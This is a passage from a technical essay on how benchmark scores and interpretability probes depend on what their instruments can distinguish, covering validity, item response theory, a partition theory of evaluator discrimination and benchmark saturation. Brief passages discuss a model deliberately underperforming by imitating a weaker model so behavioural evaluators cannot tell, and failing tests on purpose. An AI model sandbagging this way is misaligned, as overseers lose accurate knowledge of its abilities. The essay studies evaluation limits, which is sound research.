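# How far benchmark scores and interpretability readouts depend on what their instruments can tell apart

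## What it means for a test or a probe to tell things apart

Researchers, developers and regulators learn what an AI model can do mostly by testing it. They give it a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers, or they use interpretability methods to read the numbers it computes while processing text. A short result, such as 84 out of 100, then summarises a lot of behaviour or computation. That result depends both on the model and on which differences the test or method can detect.

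A judge that reads only the final answer of a solution can't tell whether the method was sound. Suppose two models correctly simplify 16/64 to 1/4. One divides the top and bottom by 16. The other crosses out the 6 in each number, a method that would wrongly turn 16/62 into 1/2. The judge gives both models full marks. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the cancelled sixes to illustrate one of six ways in which models reach correct answers by unsound methods. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) uses a judge of this kind, a language model that receives the problem, the reference answer and the tested model's final answer.

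How much flawed reasoning an answer-only mark hides depends on how strictly readers define "sound". For *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues had mathematics graduate students read solutions to 146 competition problems, written by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two reasoning models of early 2025. The models got 80.1% of the answers right, but the readers, who required every step to follow from the ones before, accepted the reasoning behind only about half of those right answers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found less serious errors. Among 24 solutions with a correct answer and an error somewhere in the working, only two had a substantive failure in the argument for the answer. The other errors were in exploratory or repaired passages, in side claims, or in calculations that did not affect the conclusion. An answer-only judge gives all these solutions the same mark,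 so it cannot help settle which finding is nearer the truth.

### The parts of a measurement

From here on, an instrument is whatever turns a model's behaviour or internal numbers into a result, including the questions, the software that runs them, the scoring rule and the judge. The evaluator is the person, program or model that gives the verdict, and the examinee is the model under test. People usually want to know about a construct, a property such as reasoning ability that they cannot observe directly and have to infer from things they can.

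In an invented example, a developer wants to know how well three models, Ash, Birch and Cedar, can multiply. She writes 100 questions, from 7 × 8 up to 312 × 54, and a short program compares each reply with an answer key, character by character. Such exact matching is common. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 81.3% used it for at least part of the scoring.

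Ash scores 92, and Birch and Cedar each score 84. Birch got sixteen products wrong. Cedar got every product right, but it puts a comma into numbers of five digits or more. Sixteen of the answers are that long, and the scoring program marks Cedar's versions wrong because they don't match the key, which has 16848 where Cedar writes 16,848.

| Model | Score by exact match | Score with commas accepted | Pass mark of 80, commas accepted |
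|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 92 | 92 | pass |
| Birch | 84 | 84 | pass |
| Cedar | 84 | 100 | pass |

The construct here is skill at multiplication, the examinees are the three models, and the evaluator is the matching program. The models are the same in every column.

### Resolution, reliability and validity

Resolution, a term from the physical sciences, is the smallest change in a measured quantity that perceptibly changes an instrument's reading. This definition comes from JCGM's *4.14 resolution*, an entry in the international vocabulary of measurement terms, which adds that resolution can depend on noise. On a 100-question test, the score moves in steps of one point, so it does not reflect any difference in skill too small to change an answer. If a model's score also varies by a point or two between runs, the effective resolution is coarser than one point. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026)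 gives the example of a method called "better" for scoring 7.4 rather than 7.2 on MT-Bench, a benchmark judged by a language model, when almost nobody reports what gap such a benchmark can resolve.

Reliability is the extent to which the instrument gives the same result on repetition, and it depends on what is repeated. The developer could put the same questions to the same model again, or reword the prompt. If she had trained the model herself, she could train it again from a different random starting point, or seed, and test that copy. *Measured or Real?* (2026) treats both prompts and training seeds as sources of noise in measurements computed from trained models. A test can give consistent results across one but not the other.

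Suppose the multiplication test passes all these checks and every score repeats to within a point. The test is then fine-grained and reliable, but it still puts Ash eight points above Cedar, the only model that never made a mistake in multiplication. Cedar's score of 84 is exactly right as a count of correct products in the key's notation, but it doesn't measure how well Cedar multiplies. This is a problem of validity, which Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) define in *Measurement to Meaning*, following the standard definition in educational testing, as the degree to which evidence and theory support a proposed interpretation of the scores. The same scores can therefore support a modest claim but not an ambitious one. For example, if a system solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems, they find it reasonable to infer that it can also answer textbook questions in linear algebra,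 but a much bigger leap to infer that it reasons like a human expert.

Real evaluations have cases like Cedar's comma. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) uses the category "grader error" only for cases in which the model answers correctly and the evaluator marks it wrong. It reports that this happens mainly with rule-based programs that miss an equivalent form of the right answer.

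The last column of the table shows the reverse failure. The developer has repaired the program, so the test now measures multiplication, but she reports only whether each model reached 80, and all three did. This result is too coarse to separate a model that gets sixteen products wrong from one that gets none wrong. It may be good enough for a buyer who only needs to know that a model reaches 80, but it is useless for choosing among the three.

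*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic account of how to defend a claim about something unobservable. Its leading example is a questionnaire whose scores correlate at .50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed an exam. A psychologist who uses the questionnaire only to predict sweating needs only that correlation. If he claims that it measures proneness to anxiety, he needs other evidence, because it might instead measure academic ambition. To choose between the two explanations, he can look at how the scores relate to ratings of tenseness, to diagnosis and to social class. Similarly, the developer needs more evidence when she moves from "Ash matched the key 92 times" to "Ash is good at multiplication", and more still if she goes on to "Ash can reason mathematically".

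### Four meanings of discrimination

Writers on testing use the word "discrimination", or the related word "discriminant", for four different things, and the multiplication test contains examples of all four.

In everyday talk about benchmarks, a test discriminates if it gives different models different scores. The exact-match test separates Ash from Birch by eight points and leaves Birch and Cedar tied. Whether a test discriminates depends as much on the models being tested as on the questions. The same test would give equal scores to three models that never err and never write a comma.

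Item response theory, a branch of the study of mental tests that models answers question by question, uses the word for a property of a single question. In its common two-parameter form the chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the examinee's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is its item discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. With a = 2, an examinee one unit below the question's difficulty succeeds 12% of the time and an examinee one unit above it succeeds 88% of the time. With a = 0.5 the two figures are 38% and 62%, so a single answer is much weaker evidence about who is abler. A high a helps only near the right difficulty. All three models know 7 × 8, and that question does nothing to rank them however steep its curve may be further down the scale.

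In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) uses "telling apart" in a more basic sense, for whether an agent can distinguish two inputs at all. He describes every agent by its discrimination partition, which divides all inputs into groups whose members look the same to that agent. Suppose Birch cannot distinguish 312 × 54 from 321 × 54. It must then give the same reply to both, and since the products are 16,848 and 17,334, at least one reply is wrong. Telling the questions apart is necessary for getting both right, but it is far from sufficient, since a program that only repeats its input distinguishes every question and still cannot multiply.

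Evaluators also partition answers, and the 16/64 case and the comma are both problems with that partition. The exact-match program puts 16848 and 16,848 into different groups, although they belong together in a test of multiplication. The grader in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* should put them in one group, because its rubric accepts a change of notation. But both evaluators put a product the model worked out in the same group as one it remembered, so a developer can't use either set of marks to tell the two apart.

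Evidence of discriminant validity helps defend an interpretation of a measure by showing that the measure is suitably unrelated to measures of other constructs. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) points out that a test can fail by correlating too well with tests of something else. Its classic example is the George Washington Social Intelligence Test. The sense of humour part of that test correlated at .48 with a comprehension test from a separate mental alertness battery, but at only .30 and .31 with two other parts of the social intelligence test. Such correlations give little reason to believe that social intelligence is a separate trait.

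The same check would reveal the problem with the comma. If, across many models, scores on the multiplication test correlated as closely with scores on a number-formatting test as with scores on a second multiplication test, the developer would have no grounds for calling hers a test of multiplication. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applies this reasoning to real benchmarks. If results on one mathematics benchmark correlate no better with results on another than with results on geography or history trivia, there is no evidence that they reflect a specifically mathematical ability.

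Campbell and Fiske also place reliability and validity on one continuum. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between two attempts by methods as different as possible. Running the multiplication test twice checks its reliability. Comparing its scores with how well the models total a batch of invoices is much closer to checking its validity, and that comparison would make Cedar's score look odd.

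### How a probe reads a model

A benchmark measures what a model writes, while a probe uses the computations that produce the writing. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. The model has a stack of layers, and each layer computes new lists from the previous ones. These numbers, often thousands per token, are the model's activations. To build a probe, a researcher runs the model on many inputs already labeled for some property, saves the activations at one layer, and trains a small classifier to predict the property from them. The simplest classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the sum exceeds a threshold. The researcher then tests the trained classifier on inputs that were not used to train it.

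For the multiplication test, she might train a probe to predict, from the activations after Cedar has read a question, whether the product has five digits or more. Like the matching program, the probe is an instrument with its own partition. If the activations were just two numbers and the probe's weights were 1 and 0, the states (3, 1) and (3, 9) would both give a reading of 3. Different readings from a fixed probe prove that the model's states differed, but equal readings do not prove that the states were equal. Mahran concludes in general that wherever a probe merges states the model can produce, it cannot establish that a distinction is absent.

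A probe also has a resolution, set by how far the activations must move before its reading changes by more than noise, and a reliability, which the researcher can check by retraining it on a fresh sample of questions. She also has to defend the validity of its readings, as she does for a score. The product of two two-digit numbers never has five digits, and the product of two three-digit numbers always has at least five. A probe trained and tested only on such pairs could therefore be right every time by detecting the length of the question, even if nothing in the activations showed that Cedar had begun to work out the product.

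Benchmark scores and probe readings therefore raise the same two questions. The first is how much of the result comes from the instrument. For Cedar, the instrument accounts for sixteen points, which are easy to find only because the example is small enough to inspect by hand. The second is whether dependence on the instrument makes a result less objective. Cedar's score of 84 is the same whoever runs the program, but it is still an incorrect measure of Cedar's multiplication. Thermometers are also instruments, though, and Cronbach and Meehl recall that people first trusted mercury readings because they roughly agreed with how hot things felt, and later came to rely on the thermometer over touch as the better guide to temperature.

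## The evaluator's own distinctions as a limit on what a test can show

When a model completes a task, evaluators learn that it can do that task, but they learn much less when it fails, because a better prompt or better tools might have let it succeed. For this reason, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can put a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. In one of their examples, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of memory error) in the security benchmark CyberSecEval 2. After a project called Naptime gave it new scaffolding (the software and instructions that surround a model while it works), it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

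This explanation places the difficulty in the examinee, which may have abilities that nobody has yet brought out. In an October 2026 preprint, Mahran argues that the evaluator is a second source of difficulty, because even evaluators who could bring out everything a model can do would miss any part of it that they could not tell apart from something else. The argument is mathematical and includes no new experiments, so its weight depends on whether real evaluations meet its assumptions.

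### Percepts, groups and refinement

The model has few parts. An agent, which may be an evaluator or an examinee, receives an input s from a set of possible inputs. Its perception map P turns the input into a percept, the internal state that the input produces. Its emission map E turns the percept into a reply. The behaviour of an agent A is the two maps in succession:

β_A(s) = E_A(P_A(s))

Two inputs belong to the same group of A's discrimination partition exactly when they produce the same percept, P_A(s) = P_A(s′).

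One partition refines another if each of its groups lies inside a group of the other. For example, sorting letters by street and town refines sorting them by town. Two partitions are incomparable if neither refines the other. Sorting by town and sorting by weight are incomparable, since letters to the same town can differ in weight and letters of the same weight can go to different towns. Mahran calls one agent at least as sharp as another when the first agent's partition refines the second's, and he expects that agents with different designs will usually be incomparable.

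The theory's single axiom, already built into the formula above, is that an agent's behaviour depends on the input only through its percept. This rules out memory, because the same input must always get the same reply, whatever came before it. It also seems to rule out ordinary language models, whose output is partly random. Mahran handles this by counting the random seed as part of the input, so two runs of one prompt with different seeds have different inputs.

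Researchers who apply the theory can choose what counts as part of the agent. If they count only the bare model, a new prompt or web search result is a new input. If they also include its prompts and tools, changing the tools produces a different agent, which may have a different partition.

### Why a verdict cannot vary within a group

Mahran proves from the axiom that whatever an agent computes from its percepts is the same for all inputs that the agent groups together. Everything else depends on this lemma. The proof is that a verdict is some function g of the percept, so if P_A(s) = P_A(s′), then g(P_A(s)) = g(P_A(s′)).

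The lemma holds however complex g is. A judge that sees only the answer cannot separate the two ways of simplifying 16/64, even with a longer rubric or more time to think. The same limit applies to anything else the agent computes, including a report on its own abilities. An agent that cannot separate two inputs gives the same report for both, so the report cannot reveal the blind spot.

Mahran then defines a test as a set of inputs with a set of acceptable replies for each. An evaluator can grade the test, in his sense, if any two inputs it cannot separate have the same acceptable replies. Suppose the inputs are solutions, and an acceptable reply correctly states whether the solution's reasoning is valid. An answer-only judge cannot grade this test, because it cannot separate a valid solution from a flawed one when both end in 7, and the two have different acceptable replies. It must judge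 replies to both by the same rule, so for at least one of them it accepts a wrong reply or rejects a right one.

### Two halves of an asymmetry

If an examinee merges two inputs that have no acceptable reply in common, as Birch did with 312 × 54 and 321 × 54, then by the lemma it must fail at least one of them when the evaluator asks both. The evaluator only has to tell these two inputs apart, even if the examinee draws any number of finer distinctions elsewhere. Mahran calls this detection from below.

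Now suppose instead that the examinee B is at least as sharp as the evaluator A. Each of B's groups lies inside one of A's, so B's percept of an input settles which of A's groups the input is in. There is therefore a map h, which Mahran calls the coarsening map, that turns B's percepts into A's:

P_A(s) = h(P_B(s))

If an agent C draws no distinctions beyond A's, its replies have the form E_C(P_A(s)) for some emission map E_C. B can give the same reply as C to every input s by applying h to its own percept and then applying E_C, because E_C(h(P_B(s))) = E_C(P_A(s)). Mahran calls this emulation from above. Since the replies are identical, asking more questions, choosing them adaptively or asking them in random order does not help the evaluator tell B from C.

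The two halves differ because an agent can ignore a distinction it perceives but cannot respond to one it doesn't. But Mahran's emulation result shows only that a suitable emission map exists. B may not use that map, and may not be able to compute it.

### The echo test

Mahran's favourite test comes from an earlier paper about people, *Perception Lie Paradox* (Mahran, 2012). The paper describes a dialogue in which one person says "Hello" and the other repeats it. The first supposes that the second understood the word in the same way, but the second could repeat it just as well while consistently attaching a different meaning to it. Similarly, two people could agree all their lives that tomatoes are red while seeing different colours. Mahran then imagines a judge who can observe percepts directly. Like a probe, this judge can establish that two percepts differ but not that they are the same.

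In the echo test of the 2026 preprint, the evaluator sends an input s and accepts any reply y that it cannot distinguish from s, meaning that P_A(y) = P_A(s). The examinee does not have to return the same words. The test requires that replies can also serve as inputs to the evaluator, which is true of language models because their prompts and replies are both text.

Mahran proves that the echo test is complete for the tests an evaluator can grade. He borrows the term "complete" from complexity theory, where a complete problem stands for its whole class. The proof compares how the examinee and the evaluator group inputs. The examinee gives the same reply to every input in a group, so it can pass a test only if each of its groups has a reply that is acceptable for all the inputs in it. In the echo test, no reply is acceptable for two inputs that the evaluator puts in different groups. The examinee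 can therefore pass on every input only if each of its groups lies inside one of the evaluator's, meaning that its partition refines the evaluator's.

Suppose an examinee of that kind takes another test that the same evaluator can grade. All the questions in any one of the evaluator's groups have the same acceptable replies, so the same is true of each of the examinee's groups. As long as every question has an acceptable reply, the examinee distinguishes enough to pass that test too. Passing any other gradable test therefore proves nothing about the examinee's discrimination that passing the echo test does not. The theorem assumes that each of the evaluator's groups contains at least one possible reply.

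If the evaluator tries every input, a pass on the echo test proves that the examinee separates everything the evaluator separates. It does not show whether the examinee separates more, or how much more, because the examinee's replies would be the same either way. A pass also does not show whether the evaluator's distinctions were fine enough for its purpose, since a pass from an evaluator that is too coarse looks the same as one from an adequate evaluator.

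A failure is weaker evidence. It proves that the examinee merges at least one pair that the evaluator separates only if the examinee always passes when its partition allows. If the examinee might fail on purpose or misjudge what the evaluator will accept, the failure proves nothing about its partition.

### Twenty solutions and four examinees

In Mahran's example, each input is a worked solution with valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9, which makes twenty possible solutions. The judge reads only the final answer, so its partition has ten groups, each with one valid and one flawed solution. In the echo test, the judge sends a solution, the examinee sends one back, and the judge accepts it if the final answers match.

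| Examinee | What it reads | Groups | Most it can pass, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | reasoning and answer | 20 | 20 |
| B′ | answer only | 10 | 20 |
| D | answer only, with 8 misread as 3 | 9 | 18 |
| D′ | reasoning and answer, with 8 misread as 3 | 18 | 18 |

B notices whether the reasoning is valid but ignores this and replies with a valid solution that has the same final answer. B′ never looks at the reasoning and replies in the same way. Their solutions are identical all twenty times, so the judge cannot tell which of them reads the reasoning. A judge that also read the reasoning could tell, because B could then match all twenty solutions. B′ could match at most ten, since it must give the same reply to the valid and the flawed solution with each answer.

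D cannot tell answers of 3 from answers of 8, so it gives the same reply to the two solutions that end in 3 and the two that end in 8. If that reply ends in 3 or 8, D fails on the two solutions with the other answer. With any other ending, it fails on all four.

D′ makes the same mistake about 8 but reads the reasoning. Its partition is incomparable with the judge's, because only D′ of the two separates valid from flawed solutions, and only the judge separates 3 from 8. At best D′ scores 18, the same as D. It scores lower than B′, even though it divides the solutions into eighteen groups and B′ into only ten. The echo test gives no credit for distinctions that the judge cannot make, so its scores do not rank examinees by how much they can tell apart.

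### Passing by luck

D always fails somewhere because it always gives the same reply to the same percept. An examinee that replies at random could pass by luck if the evaluator cannot fix the seed, and Mahran gives an upper limit on how often this can happen.

Suppose the examinee merges two inputs that the evaluator separates. Its replies to both then come from a single probability distribution. Let λ₁ be the chance that a reply is acceptable for the first input and λ₂ the chance that it is acceptable for the second. No reply is acceptable for both, so λ₂ is at most 1 − λ₁. If the two draws are independent, the chance of passing both is

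λ₁λ₂ ≤ λ₁(1 − λ₁) ≤ 1/4

D′ would reach this limit on the valid solutions ending in 3 and 8 if it chose between the two answers by tossing a fair coin. Any other split lowers its chance of passing. If the evaluator asks each question m times, the chance of passing every time is at most 4^−m. Asking each question five times, for ten questions in all, brings that chance below one in a thousand. A single pass is therefore fairly weak evidence that an examinee can tell a given pair apart, but repeated passes quickly become strong evidence, provided the evaluator knows which pair to ask about.

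### Copying and competence

The proofs are short and I see no gap in them, so the important objections are about what the theorems describe. Mahran counts every route from input to reply as perception, including word-for-word copying and looking up stored answers. A program that only repeats its input therefore passes every echo test and has the finest possible partition.

Under this definition, detection from below is of little use for the many language models that can repeat a prompt. Mahran accepts this, writing that such a system is never below its evaluator and that its wrong answers are failures of competence, not discrimination. If Birch can copy out 312 × 54 and 321 × 54 correctly, its sixteen wrong products need another explanation, such as bad arithmetic. To measure competence, Mahran suggests asking for a paraphrase instead of an echo. A system that can only copy would then fail,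 but the result would depend on how well the evaluator recognises a paraphrase.

Copying causes a similar problem for evaluators. A language model judge can often repeat the whole solution it is marking, so by Mahran's definition it distinguishes a valid solution from a flawed one, even if it passes both because it never notices the flaw. For such a judge, the lemma applied to percepts rules out almost nothing. A partition that groups solutions by verdict is more useful, because a reader of the score sees only the verdict. The lemma is most restrictive when the evaluator's input is itself limited, as with a judge that sees only the final answer.

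A model must be able to tell the relevant things apart to have an ability, but telling them apart is not enough. An upper limit on what it can distinguish would therefore also limit what it can do, but passing the echo test establishes only a lower limit, which doesn't guarantee any ability. An ordinary arithmetic test is more direct evidence of arithmetical ability, however completely the echo test measures discrimination.

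Emulation from above is limited in practice because an examinee can reply exactly as another agent would only if it knows how that agent behaves and can compute its replies. Mahran's emission maps include every function from percepts to replies, even those no real model could compute. To pass for Birch on the multiplication test, Ash would have to reproduce Birch's particular wrong products, and being better at multiplication is not enough to work those out. But getting Birch's errors wrong would not by itself expose Ash, because its replies would look like those of some third model. An evaluator would need an independent idea of how honest models behave to find those replies suspicious.

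### How many questions are enough

Detection from below is certain only if the evaluator tries both members of a merged pair, and nobody can try all possible inputs. Mahran acknowledges this and does not say how many questions it would take to find a merged pair.

In the multiplication test, two three-digit numbers can make 810,000 possible questions, counting 312 × 540 and 540 × 312 separately. If a model merges only two of these questions, a random test of 100 has about a 1 in 66 million chance of including both. If it merges every question with another that has a different product, it gets at least half of them wrong, and a test of 100 would reveal this without the evaluator having to find the merged pairs.

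A modest sample is enough to detect a common failing, so the impossibility of exhaustive testing matters mainly for rare ones. A perfect score on 100 randomly chosen questions supports, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 3%, which still allows up to about 24,000 wrong answers in the full set. Whether this is acceptable depends on the use. An evaluator who worries about a few specific confusions will learn more by testing those pairs directly than by enlarging the random sample.

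### Blackwell's ordering and noisy perception

The idea that a finer source of information can imitate a coarser one is much older than AI evaluation. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) set out two ways to rank statistical experiments, which are procedures whose outcome probabilities depend on an unknown state of the world. In one, an experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, it lets a statistician achieve any expected loss that the other allows. In the other, which he called sufficiency, a statistician can add randomness to the better experiment's outcome and obtain results distributed exactly like those of the worse one.

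Blackwell first proved that sufficiency implies greater informativeness, but he could prove the converse only for problems with two possible states. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) credits Sherman and Stein with proving the converse for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and gives a new proof that removes this restriction.

*Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) explains why one direction is easy. If the worse instrument's output is a garbled version of the better one's, a user of the better instrument can garble its output in the same way and then follow whatever rule would have suited the worse instrument. The user therefore never has a reason to prefer the worse one. Mahran's coarsening map has the same role as the garbling, except that it merges percepts without adding noise.

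The theories differ in two ways. Blackwell compares two sources of information that one decision-maker might use, while Mahran compares two agents, one of which examines the other. Blackwell's theorem also allows for noise, while Mahran's partitions are exact. In his basic model, an agent either always separates two inputs or never does, but a real judge may tell a subtle flaw from a sound step seven times out of ten. Mahran leaves open whether his results extend to such graded perception.

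Some of the work on Blackwell's ordering suggests that an extension would need care. Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica observe in *Information Hierarchies* (2022) that if one of two experiments is more informative than the other, the two can always be represented by signals such that the more informative one consists of the other plus some additional information. This is again refinement, which suggests that noise is no great obstacle when there is only one evaluator and one examinee. But they also show that the result fails for some larger collections. *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (2014) proves that under Blackwell's ordering two noisy sources need not have a least upper bound, meaning a least informative source that is still at least as informative as both. Exact partitions always have one, which makes it easier to combine evaluators.

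An example from Rauh and colleagues shows how an obvious extension can go wrong. There are three possible states, which have probabilities 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4. A decision-maker earns a point for naming the second state or the third correctly and nothing when the first occurs. She can choose between two instruments, each of which shows either "low" or "high":

| State | Probability | Chance that instrument 1 shows "high" | Chance that instrument 2 shows "high" |
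|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3/8 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Second | 3/8 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Third | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |

Instrument 1 responds differently to all three states, while instrument 2 responds the same way to the first two. A decision-maker can earn an average of 1/2 point with the seemingly coarser instrument 2, but at most 3/8 with instrument 1. Instrument 1 is good at recognising the first state, which is worth nothing to her, and it often shows "high" in the second state, which she is then likely to mistake for the third.

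An agent using instrument 1 could not imitate one using instrument 2, because if it could, it could earn just as much. So if "separates" means only "responds with different probabilities", separating more no longer guarantees the ability to emulate. The example doesn't contradict Mahran's theorem, because the theorem treats the random seed as part of the input. But this is a much stronger requirement, since the examinee must be at least as sharp for every combination of input and seed.

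### Incomplete elicitation and a coarse evaluator

Mahran concludes that behavioural tests give lower bounds, as do Barnett and Thiergart. The GPT-4 Turbo case is evidence against treating the partition theory as a deeper explanation of the same facts. Scaffolding raised the model's success rate from 5% to 71% by changing what the examinee did. On Mahran's account, the scaffolding is either a new input to the model or part of a new agent, and neither explanation requires a sharper evaluator. Incomplete elicitation explains the low first score, and the partition theory adds little to that explanation.

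If a developer prompted or trained B to comment on the reasoning, B might write an excellent critique, but the answer-only judge would still read only the final answer. Better elicitation can turn failures into passes, but a pass from this judge would prove at most that the examinee can tell the ten answers apart.

The theory implies that a model could deliberately underperform by imitating a weaker model exactly, if it can make distinctions at least as fine as the weaker model's and can compute the weaker model's replies. An evaluator who sees only behaviour could not then tell the two apart.

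Neither argument shows that a failed test is worthless as evidence. Mahran's theorems concern what an evaluator can certify, and a result may make a hidden ability improbable without logically ruling it out. If several teams try hard to get a model to do something, and have independent reasons to think it is not holding back, their failures should lower their estimate of its ability. Barnett and Thiergart go further, claiming that a failed attempt on its own is not strong evidence that an ability is absent, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation is complete. They add that a model that narrowly fails at the parts of a task might learn the missing parts from examples in its prompt.

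Barnett and Thiergart allow for one case in which evaluators can manage without a true upper bound. When the danger is that people will misuse a model, only the abilities those people could draw out of it matter. Evaluators who were reliably better than any attacker at drawing out dangerous abilities could therefore treat their own failure as evidence that attackers would fail too. Barnett and Thiergart think this is possible in principle, particularly against amateurs, but that current evaluations do not meet the standard.

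## How finely a set of questions separates models

In Mahran's theory, an agent either separates two inputs or merges them. Benchmarks separate models less cleanly, because a stronger model sometimes misses a question that a weaker one gets right. The smallest difference in ability that a benchmark can detect depends on how many questions it has and how well their difficulty matches the models' ability.

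### The information in one answer

Item response theory makes the effect of difficulty precise. In its two-parameter form, the chance p of a correct answer depends on the examinee's ability θ and on the question's difficulty b and discrimination a. The information that one answer gives about θ is

I(θ) = a²p(1 − p)

The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half, so a question is most informative about models that have an even chance of getting it right. If answers are independent once ability is fixed, the information from different questions adds up, and the standard error of the estimated ability is roughly one divided by the square root of the total.

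Suppose a test has 100 questions, all with a = 1 and b = 0. On this scale, one more unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7.

| Ability θ | Expected score | Total information | Standard error of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 19.7 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 88.1 | 10.5 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 98.2 | 1.8 | 0.75 |

A model of ability 1 scores on average 23 points more than a model of ability 0, but a model of ability 5 scores only about one point more than a model of ability 4. A benchmark is saturated when the models of interest score so close to the maximum that it hardly separates them. If a model gets all 100 questions right, an evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that its ability is above about 3.5, but can't set an upper limit from the score.

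The same thing happens at the bottom of the scale, where it is called a floor effect. A model of ability −4 gets about two questions right, and the standard error is again 0.75. The effect is worse on multiple-choice tests, because weak models get some questions right by guessing. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, include a three-parameter model that adds a guessing probability to each question. If that probability is 25%, as when a model picks at random from four options, the standard error at −4 rises from 0.75 to about 3.3, while at +4 it rises only to 0.87. A score near 25% on such a test is therefore almost no evidence of how weak the model is.

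Using more discriminating questions does not fix saturation. If all 100 questions had a = 2, the standard error at ability 0 would fall to 0.10, but at ability 4 it would rise to about 2.7, because a model that strong would answer nearly every question correctly. Spreading out the difficulties helps more. With a = 1 and difficulties spaced evenly from −4 to 4, the standard error is about 0.29 in the middle and 0.40 at either end. This spread sacrifices some precision about average models to get usable precision about the strongest and weakest.

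Models now score near the maximum on many benchmarks. For *Benchmark Health Index*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected scores from the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026, then averaged them for each benchmark, giving more weight to stronger models. The average was about 89% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, so a typical model in that average missed three or four. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder collection of expert questions, the average was 38%. Developers choose which results to publish, so low scores may be missing from both averages.

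### Questions that separate no models

Even on an unsaturated benchmark, some questions separate far more pairs of models than others. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, counted how many pairs each question separates on IndiaFinBench, a benchmark of 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. If k of 12 models answer a question correctly, the question separates k(12 − k) of the 66 possible pairs. All 12 models got 143 questions right and 5 wrong, so 148 questions, more than a third of the benchmark, separated no pair. The 134 questions answered correctly by four to nine models accounted for 68.9% of all separations.

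These counts depend on which models are tested. A much weaker thirteenth model might fail many of the 143 easy questions, which would then separate it from the rest. But the twelve already include a small version of Gemma 3, with four billion parameters, so those questions are unlikely to help anyone choose between leading models. They can still confirm that a model meets a minimum standard.

Questions that separate models also differ in how sharply they do so. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted the two-parameter model to the answers of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, counting a safe response as a correct answer. Within every benchmark, the questions' discrimination varied about tenfold. A question's peak information is proportional to the square of its discrimination, so a tenfold range in discrimination means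 a hundredfold range in peak information.

Some of that spread is probably luck. If a question happens to divide the tested models perfectly into strong and weak, the fitting procedure gives it a very large a, which may not hold for other models. To check this, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models in half, used one half to choose the 25 most discriminating questions, and measured those questions again on the other half. With an ordinary fit, the questions kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two tests of whether models refuse harmful requests. Adding a statistical penalty on extreme values raised these figures to 68% and 76%. The researchers used the penalised estimates for their results, but even these somewhat overstate how well the top-ranked questions separate models.

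Discrimination also changes when a question is translated. Dhar and colleagues tested 102 models on 250 mathematics problems in eleven languages, and 103 models on 400 general knowledge questions in seven. Questions that were hard in one language tended to be hard in another, with an average correlation of about 0.5, but the average correlation for discrimination was only about 0.10. Noise is unlikely to explain the low figure, because when the researchers estimated discrimination separately from each half of the pool of tested models, the estimates within one language agreed strongly.

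This matters to anyone who builds a short test from the most informative questions or has a program choose them during the test. Dhar and colleagues kept the half of each benchmark that looked most informative and compared the resulting model rankings with those from the full benchmark. For models left out of the fitting, choosing mathematics problems by difficulty alone gave a median correlation of 0.97, and taking discrimination into account lowered it to 0.95. For general knowledge questions, the same change lowered it from 1.00 to 0.83. An evaluator who has discrimination estimates only from English should therefore not assume that the questions that best separate models in English also do so in Thai.

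Difficulty is the more stable property, but question writers do not always predict it well. Pall labelled the IndiaFinBench questions easy, medium or hard by the number of reasoning steps they needed, but accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only three of the twelve models. Researchers have to estimate how difficult a benchmark's questions really are from models' answers.

### A benchmark as a distribution over difficulty

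In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) give each question a difficulty z from 0 to 1 and treat the benchmark as a distribution of difficulties. Let Δ(z) be one model's lead over another on questions of difficulty z. The gap between the two models' benchmark scores is the average of Δ(z) over the benchmark's questions, so a different mix of questions can give a different gap.

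Changing the mix of easy and hard questions can even reverse the order of the models. Suppose one model leads another by 10 points on easy questions and trails it by 20 on hard ones. It leads by 4 points on a benchmark with 80% easy questions and 20% hard ones, but trails by 5 if the benchmark is split evenly.

Sun and colleagues prove a limit on how far the mix can distort the gap:

|gap on the benchmark − gap on the intended mix| ≤ L × W

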